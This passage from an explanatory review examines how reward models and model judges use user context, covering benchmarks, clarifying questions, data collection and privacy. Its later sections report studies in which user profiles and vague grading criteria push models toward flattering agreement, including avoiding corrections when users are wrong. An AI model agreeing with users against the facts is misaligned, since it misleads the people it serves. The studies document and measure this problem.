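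When GPT-4 also knew which answer had won, its criteria raised agreement to 90.9%. Some of that gain is leakage, since a criterion written to explain a vote can reveal the winner. But the voters' reasons could apparently often be stated in a sentence, and the prompt and answers weren't enough to recover them.

A developer who has several of a person's choices can try to infer a profile from them instead. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the users' profiles and then labelled the 1,000 test pairs as each user would. It also inferred new profiles from small samples of each user's choices. The table shows how often the model trained on reversals agreed with each user when it was given no profile, an inferred profile or the original profile.

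| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ethics and technical rigour | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2: precise and practical | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3: creative, likes stories | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4: poetic and cultural | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5: affordable and inclusive | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
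| Average | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

The first column shows the default user the model assumes when it has no profile. The model agreed with the precise, practical user 78% of the time and with the lover of stories 31% of the time, far worse than guessing. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to favor responses that the lover of stories dislikes. Two choices removed most of that harm, and 32 recovered about 85% of the average benefit of knowing the original profile.

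Real users' preferences would probably be harder to learn, because real people choose less consistently and aren't selected to differ from one another. GPT-4 invented the users in this study, made their choices and summarised them, using the same instructions for the inferred profiles as for the originals. The team also dropped profiles that gave inconsistent labels, then picked five that differed clearly from one another.

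GPT-4 Turbo, given the original profiles, matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time. When labelling, it had compared the two answers side by side and reasoned about the profile, but in the test it scored each answer alone. The way a judge is set up to use context can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

### Finding the relevant fact in a long profile

Each of those profiles was a single paragraph. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on profiles where the useful fact is one of many. They used answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to build 18 sets of values, and combined these with 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. The judge chose between two answers to a question such as whether family is important.

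None of the six models tested, which included GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, exceeded about 75% accuracy with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The 99% is partly due to the design, because the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. The 75% is still informative. The answers were the same and the full profile contained the same relevant facts, so the extra material made those facts harder to use.

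The models also applied style preferences more easily than values. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, with no instruction about which should take priority, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points. A religious user who likes warm answers could therefore get a warm secular answer instead of a cooler religious one. Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements of each kind, to check whether using 200 value statements had weakened the effect of each one, and found a similar preference for style.

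### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests newer judges on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user with a history of earlier questions. Each question came with about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave the first set of answers more than 4.8 out of 5 for covering the points and the second set less than 1.5.

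| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The judges in the first five rows had no information about the user, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have used it. Their scores show that a judge can do fairly well on general taste alone. The paper, however, presents its peak of 75.9% as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization.

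There are two likely reasons. Some of the points were things almost anyone would want, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work. The preferred answers were also better in general. Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in general quality, but their raters scored the preferred answers 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, could also pick the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time, which isn't far below some of the reward models. But rewording all the answers barely changed the accuracy of six reward models, so their accuracy didn't depend on particular phrases.

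In the more relevant experiment, Ma and colleagues retrieved up to ten of each user's earlier questions and put them in the judge's prompt, and accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of points the user would probably want. When they gave the judge that list instead, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without any history.

This result illustrates the two errors in the bound. Gemini 3 Flash made almost no mistakes when it had the true list, so its errors without the list came mostly from not knowing what the user wanted. A judge can check answers against an explicit list very well, although it helped here that the same list had guided the writing of the answers. But it lacks a reliable way to infer the list from a user's history.

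Training reward models to read user profiles gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues tried five training methods in three subject areas, with and without a profile. The profile helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but a 3-billion-parameter one in only 5. The smaller model was often more accurate, and its best result came without a profile.

It is also unclear how much a better score on this benchmark would improve an assistant, although Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer one. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was only 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and 0.37 when it was used to train the assistant. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy but came second in both downstream tests.

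### When the history contains the user's choices

A record of which answers a user chose should reveal much more about their preferences than a list of their earlier questions. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models use such a record to infer what the user likes. They trained small models to judge a new pair of answers after seeing four earlier pairs, each with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They then swapped those marks without changing the answers, using only swaps that should also reverse the user's preference on the new pair.

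For a user with the opposite taste, the models changed their verdict in just 14.05% of the cases they had originally judged correctly.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models did read the examples. On one dataset, adding the examples raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but the model reached only 53.3% on new data from the same source, barely above chance. It had probably memorised clues in the training examples, such as which questions a given user had seen, instead of learning what chosen and rejected meant. The low accuracy also affects how to interpret the 14%. If many of the original correct verdicts were lucky guesses, the models had little understanding for the swap to disrupt.

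An instruction to pay attention to the marks didn't reliably help. The share of verdicts that changed rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

The team's alternative adjusts a small part of the model's weights for each user before it scores anything. For each past pair, the update is

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a learned direction derived from the part of the model that produces scores, and η is the step size. The adjustment is meant to raise the scores of new answers that resemble the chosen ones. Swapping the chosen and rejected marks reverses the sign of the whole adjustment, so the examples' effect always depends on which answer won. With this method, 77.8% of verdicts changed after a swap. Accuracy on new pairs was 61% to 75%, depending on the dataset and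 model, compared with 51% to 60% when the examples were only in the prompt.

The largest model in these experiments had about a billion parameters, and the users were simulated. One dataset had only two users, one who always preferred the answer rated higher for helpfulness and one who preferred the answer rated higher for honesty. The experiment identifies a real failure in small trained reward models, but a leading 2026 model may not fail the same way with the same four examples.

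### Newer judges

The programming study by Itzhak and colleagues showed that newer judges respond to a clear description of the reader. No one appears to have repeated the nonsense and negative tests on the leading models of 2026, but those models would probably do better than UltraRM did.

Even with a user's full history, judges often miss answers that fail to use it properly. *PersEvalBench* (October 2026) tests whether judges can spot answers that misuse personal information or fail to use it when they should. Two human annotators each caught 34 of the 36 answers that wrongly left it out (94.4%). Kimi K2.5, the best judge with published results, caught 23 (63.9%) and also wrongly flagged 26% of the good answers. The sample of 36 is small, but the gap between the annotators and the judge is unlikely to be due to chance.

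Specialized training may help more than using a larger general model. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model for personalization that scored 93.8% and 94.6% on two of the paper's own test sets. The paper also found that larger models consistently did better. Ma and colleagues found no such pattern, so the benefit of size probably depends on how directly the context reveals the preference.

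Judges' measured performance also varies across studies because the studies compare judges with different people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge given a user's profile agreed with the majority of human annotators 90.1% of the time about which answer was more personalized and useful. The annotators were computer science students reading the same profile, so both they and the judge were relying on a description of someone else.

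*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked users of a personalized research assistant what they liked and disliked about its profiles of them, its suggested actions and its reports. Four model judges got the same papers, actions and highlights as the users, along with six worked examples, but predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer. A judge can evidently read a profile much as a stranger would and still fail to predict what the person it describes will think.

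## How can context be collected, and at what cost?

Judges use a short statement of what an answer should do much better than a long profile or a chat history. A developer who wants better preference labels therefore needs a few relevant facts about each request rather than a full profile of the user. The table compares five ways to get these facts and, in the last row, one way to use them.

| Method | Context it supplies | Main weakness |
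|---|---|---|
| A model invents a user | Purpose, expertise, wishes about format | Real users may differ |
| The assistant asks a question | Whatever the question covers | Takes the user's time, and models often ask badly |
| People judge answers to their own tasks | Everything they know, though the label may not record it | Costs more, and paid people may have no real need |
| The product stores a profile or past choices | Lasting tastes | Can be wrong, irrelevant or intrusive |
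| The program logs the display | Type of device, whether Markdown renders | Leaves out purpose and expertise |
| A judge applies criteria written for a stated user | None by itself | Somebody has to write good criteria |

### Inventing the user

Inventing users is the cheapest method, and nobody has to give up personal data. People who checked the contexts that Malaviya and colleagues generated found most of them realistic. But a realistic invented user can still choose differently from a real one.

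Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in their experiment, using the person's demographic details, values and own description of how AI should behave. GPT-4o first read and ranked the four conversations the person had held with different models. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations as well as rank them, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

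The simulated users did better at predicting each model's overall popularity, with a correlation of at least 0.98. That is a fairly easy test with only four models, and the easier version still put the top two in the wrong order. The simulated users also favored the model listed first. In the harder version, they ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random.

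Simulated users can mislead developers about AI agents too. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed 45.2% of tasks with real American participants. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

GPT-4o is now old, and better simulators exist. Invented contexts are also good enough to teach a reward model that context can change which response is better, as the training on reversal pairs showed. But they can't show how many of the people who ask about antibiotics are nurses, and a model trained on the wrong proportions can choose the wrong default answer.

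### Asking the user

An assistant can get real context by asking the user, for example, "Is this for you or for a patient?" Models rarely do this unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous by that dataset's standard. Most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but when they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5%.

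That gap, reported in May 2026, probably overstates how often the models should have asked. Many of them also flagged clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity was a tendency to say yes. AmbigQA also counts fine distinctions as ambiguity, even when they wouldn't matter to most users. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.1, so the results are already out of date.

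Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each request had a hidden list of preferences that settled its meaning. For example, "senior" employees could mean the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. For up to ten turns, a simulated user used the list to answer the model's relevant questions and correct its wrong assumptions.

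Both models usually answered straight away. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the average number of faults per conversation on AmbigQA. An irrelevant question counts for less if it comes early.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
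| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The plain instruction to ask removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of conversations and produced many useless questions. The tuned prompt, which the team developed by reviewing faults in 600 earlier conversations, gave the best balance. It also had the highest share of faultless conversations on the other two benchmarks, which involved database queries and charts. Some of this advantage may come from tuning on the same benchmarks. Even with this prompt, at least 55% of conversations contained a fault.

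Final accuracy on AmbigQA varied much less, from 59.8% to 64.7% across these three instructions, because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption. A patient may not notice that an answer is based on a wrong assumption. Every request in the test was also ambiguous, so the test didn't measure how often the tuned prompt would make a model ask for clarification when the request was already clear.

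### Why training may discourage questions

A judge who sees only the first reply must compare a complete answer with a clarifying question that doesn't explain anything yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this leads annotators to prefer complete answers that assume too much. The model judge in *Diverging Preferences* also scored requests for clarification lower.

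In an invented example, 70% of people who ask about antibiotics want a short answer and 30% want a long one. An answer of the length the user wants is worth 10 points, an answer of the other length is worth 4, and having to reply to a question first subtracts 1 point. Giving everyone the short answer is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points on average, while asking first which one they want is worth 10 − 1 = 9. But a judge who sees only the opening reply might give the question 3 points, and training on that score would teach the assistant not to ask.

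In general, asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the share of users who are happy with the default answer, L is what the others lose by getting it, and c is the cost of the question. In the example, 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is more than 1. If 90% of users wanted the short answer, the left side would be only 0.6 and the assistant should just answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose delaying the label until the annotator has replied to the clarifying question and seen the answer that follows. A direct answer wins if it does equally well, which discourages needless questions. With simulated annotators and small open models, this led to a 4% to 5% improvement on a measure of how well the answers matched what users expected.

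Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by the average value of simulated conversations that could follow it. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, while the forward-looking score favoured the question. This single case shows that considering later turns can change which reply is preferred.

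The assistant trained this way also did better than the original Llama model with real people. In a study of 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. People spent 15.6% less time with it than with a version that was only instructed to ask questions, which implies that they were about 6% slower with the instruction alone than with the original model.

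On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked more needless questions, seeking clarification on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Newer methods reward good questions more directly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that targets none of the missing facts, and gives 1 point for a question that covers them all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Both methods need a known correct answer, and an answer key can't show whether a user wants three sentences or 500 words.

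Instead of asking the user for context, an assistant could state its assumption, as in "Here is a short explanation for a general reader." Training might discourage that too. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. This evidence is only indirect, because stating an assumption is different from sounding unsure.

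### Real tasks and stored profiles

People who judge answers to their own questions, as SEAL Showdown's users do, know the context, but their labels include it only if someone asks them for it or logs it.

The cost depends on how much work each person does. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, which comes to about £10 per person and 65p per conversation. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for a single conversation, in which the person wrote a whole document.

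Paid participants may also have no real need for an answer. Petrova and colleagues let people choose their own topics, but someone who has to pick a topic to get paid may pick one they don't care about. Privacy precautions can make tasks even less realistic. Wu and colleagues asked people to leave out identifying details and to write only about public knowledge or fiction. This was sensible for a dataset intended for release, but it excluded the personal circumstances that can make context important.

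Observing people's behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them what they prefer. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, signals such as which model people spoke to first matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

A stored profile saves users from repeating themselves, and some of its contents stay accurate over time. About 22 months after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study agreed that the description still fitted, although 47% edited it when they had the chance.

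Extracting preferences automatically is less reliable. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn conversations into notes on users' preferences, such as "show each step" when solving algebra. The model found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the preferences it extracted were correct. The system relies on a later stage to filter out irrelevant notes. In tests with simulated users, the full system reduced user effort but barely improved success on mathematics and coding tasks.

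Even an accurate profile of a user can be misleading for a particular request. For example, a nurse who usually wants technical detail may be asking about antibiotics on behalf of a patient who doesn't want it.

### Display and criteria

Display is the easiest context to collect. When the user votes, the program that shows the answer can log whether it renders Markdown and whether it is running on a phone, without asking the user anything. The logged fields need to describe what the person saw, and the device tier in UXBench Pro's profiles does not do this. No published study appears to have tested whether adding display fields to labels improves a reward model.

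Once a developer knows the context, a person or a model can turn it into criteria for grading. If the nurse wants to explain to a patient why antibiotics won't help a cold, a judge could check that the answer:

- makes no false statements
- explains that antibiotics don't work against viruses
- avoids unexplained technical terms
- takes less than a minute to read aloud

Judges can be very good at checking an answer against a list of the points the user wanted, as Gemini 3 Flash was in *Personalized RewardBench*. But a simple count of satisfied criteria could still rank a short, clear and false answer first, so a false statement should disqualify an answer.

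Vague criteria can also reward answers that leave users' mistakes uncorrected. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write grading criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The models trained to emphasise the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for neutral criteria.

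The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values because they seemed likely to reward flattery. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a criterion such as "under 80 words" leaves less room for this problem than "supportive" does.

### One label, before and after

The label for the antibiotics question could change depending on who the answer is for. In this invented case, a paid annotator judging for an average adult preferred the long answer, but the nurse, who has a patient waiting, prefers the short one.

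| Field | Before | After | Would the nurse share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How do antibiotics work against bacteria? | Same | Already has |
| Answers | A: three sentences. B: 500 words with headings | Same | Not personal |
| Preferred answer | B | A | Probably |
| Who judged | – | The person who asked | Probably |
| Purpose | – | Explaining to someone else | Probably, from a short menu |
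| Reader's knowledge | – | Beginner | Probably |
| Wishes about the answer | – | Short, plain language | Probably |
| Display | – | Phone, Markdown renders | Perhaps, if the categories are broad |
| Earlier conversation | – | None | Less likely, if there were one |
| System prompt | – | The hospital's instructions | The hospital would decide |
| Source of the context | – | User's statement and program log | Not personal |

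The record describes what the reader knows instead of the nurse's occupation. A field containing only "nurse" might lead a reward model to prefer the technical answer, which would be wrong here. The source field matters because a model's guess about the purpose deserves less trust than the user's own statement of it.

The last column is an estimate based partly on a survey by Kirk and colleagues, who asked 530 people about six kinds of data that an AI model could use to personalise its answers. Participants rated each kind from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be, how much control they would keep, and how comfortable they would feel.

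| Kind of data | Useful | In control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the person wrote | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographic details | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

People were most comfortable with information they had deliberately provided. They considered chat history almost as useful as their own ratings, but felt much less in control of it.

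People who are comfortable with personalisation may not consent to having their data in a training set, and these participants had already agreed to let researchers link their data across two studies. Real consent rates could therefore be lower than these scores suggest, especially for health questions, where the purpose alone can reveal an illness. The survey also didn't cover devices.

### Flattery and stereotypes

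Giving an assistant a profile of its user can make it agree with the user when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message raised the rate of it by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match with the user mattered more than the extra text.

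These messages were meant to provoke flattery, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another risk of stored memories, that an assistant will confirm something about the user that isn't in its memory.

Preference labels can favor agreeable answers, particularly when people judge replies to their own claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied replies to users who had made unsound moral or interpersonal claims. In arena votes, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer won 2.3 points less often. The datasets differ in many ways, so this doesn't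 prove that personal involvement caused the difference, but it is a reason to have someone else check the facts when users judge their own conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction. A field such as "reader is a beginner" should carry less risk than a paragraph about the user's beliefs, because it contains no belief for the model to agree with, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

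Choosing which fields to collect can also reduce stereotyping. Earlier studies found that naming a demographic group could mislead model judges, and that describing a user as less educated made one Claude model less accurate. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, answers based only on demographic details were rated 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for answers also based on a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations. Differences in length may explain part of that gap. Even so, "wants plain language" is a safer instruction than "left school at 16", which leaves the model to guess what the person needs.

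### Too few labels for each kind of user

Recording more fields also leaves fewer labels for each combination of values. Four purposes, three levels of knowledge and three types of display make 36 combinations. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would have about 1,100 for each combination if users were spread evenly across them, which real users wouldn't be. HUMAINE collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of its 22 groups. Its 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so each group supplied only five to seven comparisons per pair on average.

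Petrova and colleagues dealt with this by analysing all the comparisons together. Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall score, then adds adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

score for a voter = overall score + age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

The method keeps each adjustment close to zero unless the data supports a larger one, so the estimate for a small group also uses data from everyone else. In the antibiotics example, a developer could estimate 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 adjustments per model instead of 36 separate scores. But adding adjustments together can't represent an effect that appears only in one combination, such as long answers that fail only for beginners on phones.

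### Keeping personal data out of the labels

Broad categories help with privacy as well as with sparse data. "Phone" reveals less than an exact model and screen size, and "explaining to someone else" reveals less than a sentence about a patient. Categories don't guarantee anonymity, because fields that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined, and the prompt itself may contain a name or an unusual illness. A developer can lower the risk by dropping rare combinations and keeping the labels private, though private labels are harder for outside researchers to check.

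A developer can also use the context only when the assistant answers. The nurse writes "for a patient, in three sentences", the assistant follows the request, and the developer stores neither the request nor the reply for training. The developer can still train the reward model to follow such requests with data from paid volunteers and invented users, since training on reversal pairs also improved judgments about system prompts.

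This protects users who supply context, but it doesn't help those who don't know what to mention. The developer also wouldn't learn how often nurses ask on behalf of patients. It could estimate that from a small, regularly refreshed sample of volunteers, without keeping a permanent profile of every user.
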